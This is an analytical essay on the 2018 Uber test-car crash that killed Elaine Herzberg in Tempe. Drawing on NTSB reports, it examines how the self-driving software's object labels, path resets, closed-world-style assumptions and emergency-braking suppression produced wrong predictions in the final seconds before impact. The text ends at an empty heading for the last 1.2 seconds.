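# The 2018 Uber Crash in Tempe and the Assumptions Built into Its Self-Driving Software

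## The crash, the vehicle's software and the closed-world assumption

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted it with its own automated driving system (ADS), made up of sensors, computers and software. ATG was still developing the ADS and tested it on public roads with an employee, called the vehicle operator, in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. One operator was in the car that night.

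The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for twenty months. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The ADS had been in control for about 19 minutes when the car approached in the right-hand lane at 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Herzberg was walking east, away from the median. The northbound side of Mill Avenue is 51 feet wide there because two left-turn lanes begin to form beside the two through lanes, so she had a good deal of road to cross before reaching the car's lane. The front of the car hit her at 39 mph. She died at the scene, and the operator was not hurt. The NTSB did not name Herzberg; her name comes from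 press coverage such as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

### How the software divided the work of driving

In 2018 developers usually built driving software as a chain of modules, each passing its results to the next. Twelve days before the crash, Matt Ranney presented Uber's version at a software conference in London. The diagram in his *Inside a Self-Driving Uber* (2018) runs from sensors through perception, prediction, planning and controls to the vehicle. It also includes navigation, localisation and the rider's request.

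*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes what each stage does in systems of this kind. Perception turns raw sensor readings into a description of the surrounding objects, with each one's class, position and speed. Prediction forecasts those objects' paths over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecasts to work out a safe and comfortable path for the car. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

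Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and a van is 40 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 12. Perception outputs an object with the class "vehicle" and the van's position and speed. Prediction projects the van's path along the lane. Planning calculates that the car would reach the van in five seconds at its present speed, and sets a lower one. Control applies the brakes. If perception had reported the van as parked, or missed it, the later stages could have worked perfectly and still produced the wrong speed.

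Each stage passes little information to the next. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining perception with prediction, points out that modules often pass on only a few selected descriptors, such as position, velocity, acceleration and distance. Later stages don't receive whatever else was in the camera image or the laser readings. Ranney's slides on testing describe two kinds of simulation. One replays recorded sensor data through the whole chain. The other omits the sensors and perception, and a game engine generates "perception output" and feeds it straight into prediction. This works because prediction and planning need nothing from the sensors beyond that output.

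A known weakness of this arrangement is that an error in one module can cause errors in the modules after it. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, a small mistake in perception that can lead to a wrong path and then to a collision. The arrangement also makes a crash easier to study, because engineers can look at what each module passed on and find the stage at which things went wrong. Many developers have since moved from this modular design, which the Tempe car used, to a single neural network that turns sensor input into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez date this shift to 2024 and 2025. The stages are harder to separate in a single network.

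The ADS also relied on a map, and ATG's cars could drive themselves only on routes that the company had mapped in advance by driving them manually with the sensors recording. The map held road markings, kerbs, traffic signals, signs, the slope and curvature of the road, and fixed objects such as buildings. While driving, the ADS compared its sensor data with the map to work out where the car was. The software therefore had a detailed inventory of the street's fixed features before the car set off, but it had to build its inventory of moving objects during the drive.

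### What the sensors contributed

The car relied mainly on three kinds of sensor for that work. Lidar measures the distance to objects by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The Volvo's single lidar unit, mounted on the roof, had a range of more than 100 metres in every direction. It detected and classified objects, and also supplied data for mapping the route and checking the car's position on the map. Radar measures distance in the same way, using radio waves. Each of the car's eight radars alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wider one reaching 65 metres.

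Cameras record what lidar and radar cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light or the text on a sign. The forward camera also helped to detect and classify obstacles. A camera's detection range depends on the object's size and on visibility, whereas lidar and radar supply their own illumination, which was an advantage because the crash happened at around ten in the evening. The ADS used all three kinds of sensor to classify objects.

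The ranges are easier to judge as time. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres every second, so 100 metres of lidar range straight ahead is about five seconds of driving, and the long radar scan is about nine. The car also carried twelve ultrasonic sensors, but these reach only five metres, or a quarter of a second at that speed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical report behind the Board's final one, neither they nor the near-range cameras were in use at the time. (The two documents disagree on the number of cameras: ten in the technical report, eleven in the final one. The itemised list in each adds up to eleven.)

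### The closed-world assumption

The other idea needed to understand this case comes from the study of databases. Raymond Reiter (1977), a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, asked in *On Closed World Data Bases* what a computer should answer when a database doesn't record whether a statement is true or false. He wrote the paper for a workshop in Toulouse, and it appeared the next year as a chapter of the book *Logic and Data Bases*.

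Reiter's example is an airline timetable, which lists the flights that exist and the cities they connect, but not the far greater number of flights that do not exist. A traveller who finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that it does not. Reiter called this way of reading a database the closed-world assumption, under which any statement that cannot be proved from the database is taken to be false. Under the open-world assumption, the flight might still connect the two cities, so the correct answer is "not known".

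Reiter made the rule exact. Call the database DB, and let P(c) stand for any simple statement about named things, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver and Toulouse". For every P(c) that DB does not prove, add its negation:

EDB = { not-P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }

A closed-world answer is then whatever follows from DB and EDB together. An open-world answer has to follow from DB alone.

Another of his examples shows how much the two readings can differ. A school has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. Who does not teach B? On the closed reading the answer is c and d, which is what most people would say. On the open reading there is no answer, because the database records only who teaches whom, not who doesn't. Somebody would have to enter the eight negative facts by hand to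 get the same answer. That soon becomes impossible with thousands of flights and cities, so a great many databases need the closed reading in practice.

Leaving out the negative facts, Reiter wrote, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school didn't know whether a teaches C, the missing entry would wrongly imply that a does not. Reiter thought that most applications had such knowledge. An airline, for example, decides which flights exist, so its list is complete more or less by definition. Nobody decides what is on a street in this way, so a list of its contents can't be assumed to be complete.

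The closed-world assumption also requires a definite yes or no to every question, so it can't represent a partly known fact. Reiter imagines a database with a rule that every person is in one of two cities, but with the city recorded for only some people. Under the open-world assumption, a query about someone whose city is missing can return "one or the other." The closed-world assumption treats both answers as false because neither can be proved, and this contradicts the rule. Reiter proved that this kind of contradiction never arises in a large class of simpler databases, those whose rules never offer a choice between two positive conclusions.

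In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), Reiter distinguished the closed-world assumption from what he called domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. People tend to conflate the two in everyday talk of "closed worlds". In the timetable, the closed-world assumption rules out an unlisted flight between two listed cities, while domain closure rules out a city that the timetable never mentions. Applied to a driving system, "closed-world assumption" needs a somewhat looser sense that covers both, namely treating whatever a model does not contain or cannot derive as false or absent.

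The closed-world assumption need not be written down in the data. Reiter noted that in PLANNER and PROLOG, two programming languages of the period, "not" means "not provable". A programmer who uses either language adopts this assumption, whether or not anyone has decided that the data are complete. Finding out whether a system relies on it requires checking what the code does when an entry is missing.

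### Missing information or missing representation

A car may fail to slow for a person in the road because its sensors missed her, or because they detected her but the software had no suitable way to represent the data. The timetable can fail in the same two ways. An airport clerk may never hear about an extra flight, or may see the plane at the gate but cannot enter it because the computer accepts only flights from the published schedule. The flight is missing from the departures board in either case, so travellers cannot tell which problem occurred.

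Engineers need to know whether the software lacked information about Herzberg or lacked a way to represent what the sensors had picked up, because better sensors would fix only the first problem. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the ADS reported no sensor failure during the trip. This is evidence against the car having simply failed to sense her, but it doesn't rule out a lack of information. A sensor can register that something is there and still return too little detail to distinguish a woman with a bicycle from a slow vehicle.

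The NTSB's investigators wrote of the system's "functional limitations". The Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and faulted ATG for not managing limitations that ATG should have expected in a system under development. The NTSB does not describe the crash in closed-world terms, so the closed-world reading is an interpretation of the same facts and needs supporting argument.

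The closed-world assumption applies to an ADS only by analogy, because an ADS estimates positions and generates possible paths rather than proving statements from a database. The closest equivalent to an unlisted flight is a path that the prediction stage never generates. The planner avoids the paths it receives, and if none of them has a person walking into the lane, it does not slow the car for that possibility. A moving car also cannot simply answer "not known", as a database can. The practical equivalent would be to slow down until the doubt had cleared, but a car that did so for every doubtful object would make little progress in city traffic. Developers therefore have a real motive for making a closed-world assumption somewhere.

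There are at least two reasons to doubt that the closed-world reading fits the crash. One is that the failure may have been an ordinary mistake. A system can have all the right categories and still pick the wrong one, and the NTSB noted that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. The closed-world reading helps explain the crash only if the software's categories, or the movements it could predict for them, could not properly represent a person crossing where Herzberg crossed.

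The other reason is that ATG's software could classify an object as "other", meaning unknown, as well as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "bicycle". On its face, this is an open-world provision, because it let the software record that something was there without identifying it. Whether it worked as one depends on how the later stages treated objects with that label.

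## What the design documents say the software could represent and do

The fullest public account of the software's design comes from two NTSB documents, the Board's final report and the supporting technical report. Neither reproduces ATG's own specifications. An investigator prepared the technical report with a working group that included ATG's chief of staff and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. ATG could therefore correct mistakes about its software, but it also had a stake in how the software was described.

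An account like this shows how ATG intended the software to behave. It doesn't include the code, the training data, or the thresholds at which a label changed. The NTSB also cautioned, in a note to its table of crash data, that path prediction was complex and depended on many factors the table leaves out. So the published rules are an outline, and some of them depend on words the NTSB did not define, such as "continually".

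### From a label to a predicted path

The ADS tracked each object its sensors detected, calculated the object's heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". According to the NTSB's final report, the system gave some sensors priority over others when choosing a label, and recent observations priority over older ones. Favouring recent observations helps when an early label was wrong, but it probably also makes the label more likely to flip back and forth when the observations are unclear.

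The ADS then assigned the object a goal. For something in a travel lane with the label "vehicle", the goal was normally to keep moving along that lane with the traffic. The ADS combined this goal with the tracking history to generate several possible paths, and updated them each time it detected the object again. In outline:

goal = g(class, position on the map)

possible paths = f(goal, tracking history)

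Goals improve predictions in ordinary traffic. When a car enters a bend, a forecast based only on its recent movement would show it leaving the road, but software that has identified it as a car in a lane can predict that it will follow the bend. The NTSB did not explain how the ADS weighed an object's goal against its past movement when the two conflicted, as they would if an object labelled "vehicle" were moving sideways across its lane at walking pace.

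When an object's label changed, the ADS stopped using the object's tracking history. Suppose a person is 8 metres to the left of the car's lane and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. A second later she is 6.6 metres away, and software that uses both positions can calculate that she will reach the lane in a little under five seconds. If the label changes at that moment, the software can use only the 6.6-metre position, which isn't enough to calculate her speed or direction. It has to wait for another detection, and the wait starts over if the label changes again first.

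In the NTSB's example, the ADS could give a newly labelled bicycle in a travel lane the goal of moving with the traffic, even though the object had no history yet. (The technical report uses "is assigned" and the final report uses "could be assigned". The softer wording fits the crash log better, because the ADS at one point predicted no movement for a newly labelled bicycle.) The ADS could therefore predict that a person walking across the road would move like a cyclist riding parallel to the car.

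The NTSB did not say why the software discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed. One possible reason is that a label change sometimes means the tracking has confused two objects, so the old positions belong to something else. But the rule, as described, also discarded the positions when only the label had changed and they still belonged to the same object.

Safety engineers noticed this as soon as the documents came out. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, quotes an email to a system-safety mailing list from Peter Bernard Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld. Ladkin pointed out that the software cannot have a rule for objects on a collision course regardless of what they are if it restarts its calculation every time it relabels an object. He thought a decent hazard analysis would have caught the problem. He was working from a press account,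 but his description of how the software restarted its calculation matches the NTSB's.

### Unknown objects

The rules for objects labeled "other" made little allowance for things that ATG had not anticipated. The ADS assigned these objects no goal because, as the NTSB explained, an unknown object's direction of travel would also be unknown. It treated the object's current position as static, and counted the object as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path.

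This comes close to Reiter's closed-world assumption. The software had no information about where the object was going, so the prediction stage assumed it would stay where it was. An open-world treatment would have kept a range of possibilities. If an unknown object is 5 metres from the lane and might be moving at up to 2 metres per second, it could reach the lane in 2.5 seconds, and a cautious planner would slow down.

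The NTSB reported no reason for the static rule, but ATG may have adopted it to keep the car from slowing for objects such as bins and bushes. Movement distinguishes a bin from a person fairly well. The ADS calculated heading and speed for the objects it tracked, so it could in principle have treated moving unknown objects differently from stationary ones, but the rule the NTSB described did not make this distinction.

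Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, questioned the emphasis on classification. He suggested that for now there are only two kinds of object, those that pose a collision hazard and those that a car can safely hit, such as blown snow or plastic bags. Under that scheme, a person with a bicycle would have been something to avoid whichever label the software assigned. A car travelling at 45 mph still needs predictions, some seconds ahead, of which objects will enter its lane. Much of the information for those predictions could have come from the objects' successive positions, which ATG's software discarded or ignored.

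### Pedestrians away from a crosswalk

The goal assigned to a pedestrian depended on the map. According to both NTSB documents, the ADS assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian outside the vicinity of a crosswalk. The wording implies that a pedestrian near a crosswalk did receive a goal, presumably to cross there, but neither document specifies that goal or how many metres counted as the vicinity.

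According to the NTSB's final report, the ADS might still predict a midblock crossing from the velocities it had observed, provided that it continually detected the person and continually classified her as a pedestrian. In the outline above, this means the software could predict a crossing path even with an empty goal, using only the tracking history.

This made a steady label especially important for someone crossing midblock. When a vehicle's label changed, the software discarded its history but could still assign it a goal based on its lane. A person newly labelled "pedestrian" midblock would have had neither a history nor a goal, and the NTSB did not say what path the ADS predicted in that case. In the earlier example of a person walking towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second, the software could have predicted her path correctly within a second or so if it had labelled her a pedestrian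 throughout, but might never have done so if her label kept changing.

The software could represent a midblock crossing, but only if the perception stage met a certain condition. It did not assume by default that a person standing beside or in a road might be about to cross. After the crash, ATG added crossing midblock to the goals the software could assign.

### Could the software recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks?

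Many people learned a simpler version of this rule. The NTSB released more than 400 pages of reports and supporting documents on 5 November 2019, two weeks before it met to decide the cause of the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". *Uber’s self-driving cars had a major flaw* (2019), a story carried by Boston.com, said the car "wasn't designed to recognize a pedestrian outside a crosswalk". *Blind Spot*, an item in an AI newsletter, gave more detail on the mechanism, describing nearness to a crosswalk as "a feature the model used to classify pedestrians in the road".

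NBC Boston quoted an NTSB document to the same effect. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* used almost the same words, so the two accounts probably share a source and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The NTSB's documents are inconsistent on this point.

| Passage | Wording | Did location block the label? |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB final report, prediction rules | A crossing path is possible for people away from a crosswalk "when they were continually detected and classified as pedestrians" | No |
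| NTSB final report, account of the crash data | The ADS never classified her as a pedestrian "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk" | Yes |
| NTSB final report, analysis | The ADS "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not give them "an inherent goal of jaywalking" | Apparently not |
| NTSB document quoted by NBC Boston | The car was unable to "classify an object as a pedestrian unless that object was near a crosswalk" | Yes |

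The prediction rules are the best evidence that the ADS could classify a person away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. They include a rule for people there whom the ADS had continually classified as pedestrians, which would have applied to nobody if the ADS could never classify them that way. The final report's analysis also gives a different reason for the failure to classify Herzberg correctly, which is that identifying objects is "a challenging task for any ADS".

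There is also reason to doubt the passage that blames the location, because a single sentence covers both the wrong label and the wrong path. The lack of a crosswalk readily explains the wrong path, since it left the software without a goal for Herzberg, and the sentence may conflate the two failures. The paragraph was carelessly written in its first version, in the NTSB's technical report, which said the ADS initially labelled her "other", although the table next to it gives the first label as "vehicle". The Board removed that error from the final report.

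The final report kept the word "because", which is somewhat significant given that it came out after two weeks of headlines about jaywalkers. The sentence NBC Boston quoted is also hard to read more loosely. The phrase "could detect and identify pedestrians" does not explicitly add "outside a crosswalk", though the rest of the sentence suggests it.

Ladkin found it hard to believe that the software had no category for pedestrians outside crossings, because road-safety specialists have long treated pedestrians as a vulnerable group. He was assuming that the designers did what competent engineers would do, so his argument carries limited weight for a system in which he had just found a serious design error.

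The documents do not establish whether the classifier took the distance to a crosswalk into account, or how heavily. Neither NTSB report lists the classifier's inputs beyond the three kinds of sensor. Location could have affected classification even without an explicit rule, because a classifier trained mainly on people near crosswalks may do worse on people elsewhere, but no published evidence shows that this happened at ATG. The documents support only the conclusion that the software could identify pedestrians, had no default expectation that they would cross midblock, and failed to identify this one. *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, an NPR story carried by the North Carolina station WUNC, says that the car "did not recognize her as a jaywalking pedestrian", which could be true whether or not her location affected the classification.

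How well the closed-world reading fits depends partly on whether location blocked the pedestrian label. If it did, the set of things the software could recognize in the middle of the block excluded pedestrians. On the better-supported account, the software could have recognized her as a pedestrian there, and the gap was in the movements it predicted for her.

### Braking in an emergency

If an object's predicted path crossed the car's own, the ADS changed its plan, usually by gently adjusting speed or steering. ATG limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, and its jerk to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). ATG defined an emergency as any situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit.

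The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ lengthened the stopping distance because braking took 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Under both limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, compared with 29 metres if it could brake at 7 m/s² immediately. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could average 0.92 g of deceleration on that stretch of road, which would stop it in about 22 metres once the brakes were fully on. A situation could therefore count as an "emergency" under the software's limits even when it was well within the car's physical abilities.

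When the ADS detected an emergency, it began action suppression, holding back braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and calculated an alternative path. At 45 mph, the car covers 20 metres in that second. The operator received no alert when suppression began. IEEE Spectrum reported that she did, but the NTSB's final report, published later that month, expressly rules this out. The earlier technical report did not mention the point.

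If the hazard was still there after one second and the operator had not acted, the ADS checked whether it could avoid the collision within its braking limits. If it could, it braked, up to those limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake up to its limits merely to make the impact less severe.

An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve. A second later, the car would normally be closer to the hazard, so the permitted braking would be even less adequate. The ADS could therefore brake hard after suppression only if something had changed, for example if the object had moved away or the software had revised its estimate of where the object was going. If a stationary obstacle was squarely in the lane with no way around it, the ADS always gave the alert and slowed gradually.

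Suppose suppression ends with the car at 45 mph and a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. Braking within ATG's limits could not prevent the collision, but it would reduce the impact speed to just under 30 mph and the car's kinetic energy by more than half. The software was designed not to brake this way in such a situation.

The consequence also helps to reconcile two official accounts. The NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, as summarised in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, gave Uber's explanation that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. The final report instead describes a conditional rule. For a hazard that persisted, the two descriptions are nearly equivalent.

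ATG told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the developmental system might detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. Ladkin noted that a car which brakes hard where a human driver would not is likely to cause rear-end collisions, and that passengers would soon refuse to ride in it. ATG's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, but the NTSB did not say how many of these followed unexpected braking.

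The risk of false alarms justifies the one-second check better than it justifies what came after. By the end of that second, the software had confirmed that the hazard was still there, so a false alarm should have been less likely. Yet if the collision had become unavoidable by then, the design called for only a gradual slowdown. The NTSB similarly accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake to reduce the force of a crash.

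### Volvo's own safety systems

Volvo's City Safety, which was installed at the factory, could also have acted in that second. It warned the driver of an imminent collision and applied automatic emergency braking (AEB) if the driver did not react. The version in the test car could detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It could respond to pedestrians and cyclists at up to 43 mph, slightly below ATG's maximum test speed of 45 mph.

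Volvo gave ATG the access it needed to turn these functions off automatically whenever the ADS took over. They came back on when a person was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems could not run together, for two reasons. ATG's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to choose between commands if the ADS and the AEB both sent one.

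ATG's emergency rules made a conflict over the brakes between the ADS and Volvo's AEB system a realistic prospect. Action suppression held back braking when a collision seemed imminent, which is also when an AEB system is designed to brake. If Volvo's system had remained on without a priority rule, it could have commanded hard braking while the ADS was still waiting. The NTSB did not describe this case, but it follows from the two designs.

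Ladkin was fairly sympathetic to the decision. When two safety systems run side by side, engineers have to analyse every way they might interact. If one system can be in 50 states and the other in 40, there are 2,000 pairs to consider. He accepted that with one system turned off, the other would handle some situations less well. Even so, he thought that using different radar frequencies would surely have been better. ATG later did this and also agreed with Volvo on rules for which system's braking took priority, so that Volvo's systems could stay on when testing resumed in December 2018.

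The NTSB criticised ATG mainly for failing to replace the Volvo AEB it had turned off. The Board found that the ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the AEB. The ADS limited braking to 0.71 g and did not brake to mitigate a crash, and Volvo's system was more capable on both counts. Turning off the AEB might have mattered less if ATG had backed up the ADS with a safeguard of similar strength, but the remaining safeguard was the person in the driver's seat.

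### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each ATG test car carried a driver and an event tagger, who sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and noted anything unusual. ATG merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It had fitted the cars with a tablet on which the driver could log an event with one or two taps. ATG told the NTSB that the tablet made the second person unnecessary and that merging the jobs allowed it to run more test cars.

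The tablet made logging easier but did not replace the second observer. The event tagger could have spotted a hazard that the driver missed, and the NTSB believed that having a colleague present also reminded the driver of the job. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. ATG thus gave one person more to do while its software depended on that person for every emergency that its own braking could not resolve.

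According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, ATG's operators practised for scenarios with jaywalkers, cyclists, animals and drivers who broke the rules. The company required them to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal whenever the car was driving itself. The training therefore covered jaywalking, for which the software had no default goal, and on paper, at least, ATG relied on the operator to respond to an unexpected pedestrian.

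During the one-second action suppression period, the operator had to notice the hazard without an alert, judge whether it was real, and then brake or steer. She had to make that judgment because ATG expected her to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software had merely misclassified something. An operator who waited for the alert would get it only after the second had passed and the ADS had calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent the crash.

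## What the vehicle recorded in the last six seconds

The ADS had 5.6 seconds to apply these rules to Herzberg. The NTSB's final report tabulates the data the car recorded in that time.

| Time to impact (seconds) | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
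| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |
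| 0.02 | 39.0 | No entry | No entry; the operator takes the steering wheel |

Radar supplied the label at 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar supplied all the later ones. The table lists only changes in class and predicted path, so each value held until a new one appeared. For example, from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the left lane.

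### Where the log came from

ATG supplied the data and, at the NTSB's request, played back the sensor readings and the car's movements. Investigators built their timeline from the sensor output. They could check the speeds against data from Volvo's own control modules, which had recorded much of the same information about the car's motion, and the two sets agreed. They had no independent record to check the labels and predicted paths against. Volvo's safety systems might have provided a second record of what was in the road, but they were off and recorded nothing.

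Some figures changed during the investigation. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, the system first detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, with the car at 43 mph, and recognized an emergency at 1.3 seconds. The final report gives 5.6 seconds, 44.3 mph and 1.2 seconds. The preliminary report also listed the labels in a different order, beginning with an unknown object, and gave the threshold for emergency braking as 6.5 m/s² instead of the final report's 7. The sequence of events is much the same in both, although a tenth of a second makes a noticeable difference to what braking could have done.

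The table also leaves out the number of label changes between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, Herzberg's position at each step, and the software's confidence in each label. It shows one predicted path at a time, although the ADS generated several for each object. ATG's published rules can account for most of the rows, but the NTSB cautioned that prediction depended on further factors, so the rules may not fully explain any row.

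### The first detections

When the radar detected Herzberg, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb, in the part of the road where the left-turn lanes begin to form. The car was about 107 metres away. The radar estimated her speed, and the ADS labelled her a vehicle but predicted no path for her. ATG's rules generally assigned a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane. The NTSB did not explain why the ADS made no prediction in this case. A single detection may not have been enough to predict a path, or the software may not have counted the widening strip of road as a lane.

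Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The car was then roughly 100 metres away, close to the lidar range given by the NTSB, so the lidar probably detected her nearly as early as it could. The ADS treated the detection as a new object with no history and could not determine its velocity. It evidently did not carry over the radar's speed estimate. This may have mattered little, because radar measures speed best along its line of sight and she was walking almost at right angles to it.

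The ADS then relabeled the pedestrian "other" and, under its rule for unknown objects, predicted that she would stay where she was. It kept this label and prediction for a full second.

At 4.2 seconds the ADS changed her label to "vehicle". It discarded her earlier positions, as it did at every change of label, and again predicted that she would stay still. By 3.9 seconds it had kept the label long enough to build a short history of her positions. It combined this history with the goal for a vehicle in a travel lane, and predicted that she would continue along the left through lane, parallel to the car. Herzberg had just stepped into that lane, 74 metres ahead of the car, but she was crossing it at about 90 degrees to the predicted path.

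The width of the left through lane, 4.1 metres, gives a rough estimate of the pedestrian's speed. She entered the lane about 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds, so she crossed it in about 2.4 seconds, at roughly 1.7 metres per second. Her average speed from the point of first detection to the edge of the left through lane was almost the same, which suggests a brisk, steady walk. Her successive positions formed a fairly simple line across the road, even though she was hard to identify.

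### Two alternating errors

From 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, the ADS switched its label for her several times between "vehicle" and "other". After each change, it had no history and predicted that she would stand still. When the label stayed the same from one reading to the next, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. At 2.6 seconds, it labelled her a bicycle and again predicted that she would stand still. A tenth of a second later, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

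The software predicted that the object would stay still because of the resets or the rule for unknown objects, and it predicted travel along the lane because of the goals it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024), a paper on responsibility for AI-based systems, emphasises the resets. It argues that each change of classification lost the information about the pedestrian's path, so the ADS could not predict the path correctly. This fits the static predictions well but does not explain those at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, when the classification had not changed and the ADS was using some tracking history but still got her direction wrong.

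Both errors had the same effect on the planning stage, because the car's lane is clear whether the object in the next lane is stationary or a vehicle driving along it. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast that planning received therefore showed the car's lane as clear. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the ADS treated the repeated changes of label as a reason for caution. The absence of fault messages is consistent with the log, because the software did not classify a wrong prediction as a fault if it followed ATG's rules.

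The changing labels may partly reflect poor information. The NTSB found that Herzberg becomes visible in video from the ADS's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. For most of the approach, then, the camera probably contributed little to her classification, and the table does not credit it with any of the labels. (Investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than a separate dashboard video suggested, so the recordings are a poor guide to what a person could have seen.)

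This supports the view that the software lacked information it needed to classify the pedestrian. It is weaker evidence that the software lacked her position, because lidar can measure an object's position without street lighting. The NTSB also found that the automated driving system kept tracking her until the crash.

### A full second with the same label

The label remained "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the table shows no sign of a reset. This second therefore helps separate the effect of the resets from the effect of the goals. Elsewhere, the log describes a plan that stayed valid for two data points between 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact, which suggests that the system recorded data about every tenth of a second. If so, the ADS could have collected around ten consecutive positions under the same label. At her estimated walking speed, Herzberg moved about 1.7 metres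 sideways in that time, about two-fifths of the lane's width, but the prediction stayed the same.

The object's assigned goal and its tracking history implied very different paths, and the reported prediction followed the goal. Giving the goal some preference would be reasonable at first, since a cyclist may drift sideways within a lane and a few noisy positions can look like a turn. Keeping the same forecast while the object moves steadily across the lane for a second is harder to justify.

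This is fairly good evidence that the resets were not the only problem. If they had been, the prediction should have improved once the label stopped changing. Under ATG's rules, the ADS might have predicted a crossing path from the same positions if it had consistently labeled her a pedestrian. The label therefore seems to have affected what the ADS could infer from her movement, even when it kept the record of that movement.

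The evidence is indirect because the table omits the alternative paths that the ADS generated. These may have included a crossing path with too little weight to affect the plan, in which case the failure was one of weighting. The closed-world reading is stronger if the software never generated such a path for a bicycle in a travel lane.

### The plan to steer around her

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS again classified Herzberg as "other" and predicted that she would stay where she was. She was now partly in the car's lane, so the ADS treated her as a possible obstacle despite the label. It planned a path to the right of her.

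The plan to pass on the right could have been sensible for a stationary object. The car's lane is 4.1 metres wide, with a 1.2-metre bicycle lane beyond it, so an object at the left edge would leave space on the right. But Herzberg was walking from left to right as seen from the car, into the space the plan depended on. At her estimated speed, she covered about half a metre in the next 0.3 seconds.

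The plan remained valid for two more data points. At 1.2 seconds the ADS again labelled her a bicycle and placed her fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer around her. The published table does not show whether the car had begun to follow the plan. The planning stage had responded reasonably to a forecast that left out her movement.

The plan to steer around the pedestrian also delayed the software's recognition of an emergency. At 1.5 seconds before the collision, the car was about 28 metres from the point of impact and needed about 40 metres to stop within ATG's braking and jerk limits. If the software had found no way around her, it would have had to treat the situation as an emergency immediately. The operator would then have received the alert 0.3 seconds earlier, though the practical difference may have been small because the software would still have suppressed action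 for one second.

The prediction that triggered the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, was also wrong about what the pedestrian was doing. The ADS had just relabelled her as a bicycle and, despite having no tracking history for that label, immediately predicted that she would travel along the lane she occupied, which was now the car's own. When it had newly labelled her a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, it had predicted no movement, and the NTSB did not explain the difference. The ADS detected a conflict at 1.2 seconds because she was already in front of the car and it expected her to continue along the lane. None of the predictions in the log had her crossing the road.

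### The last 1.2 seconds

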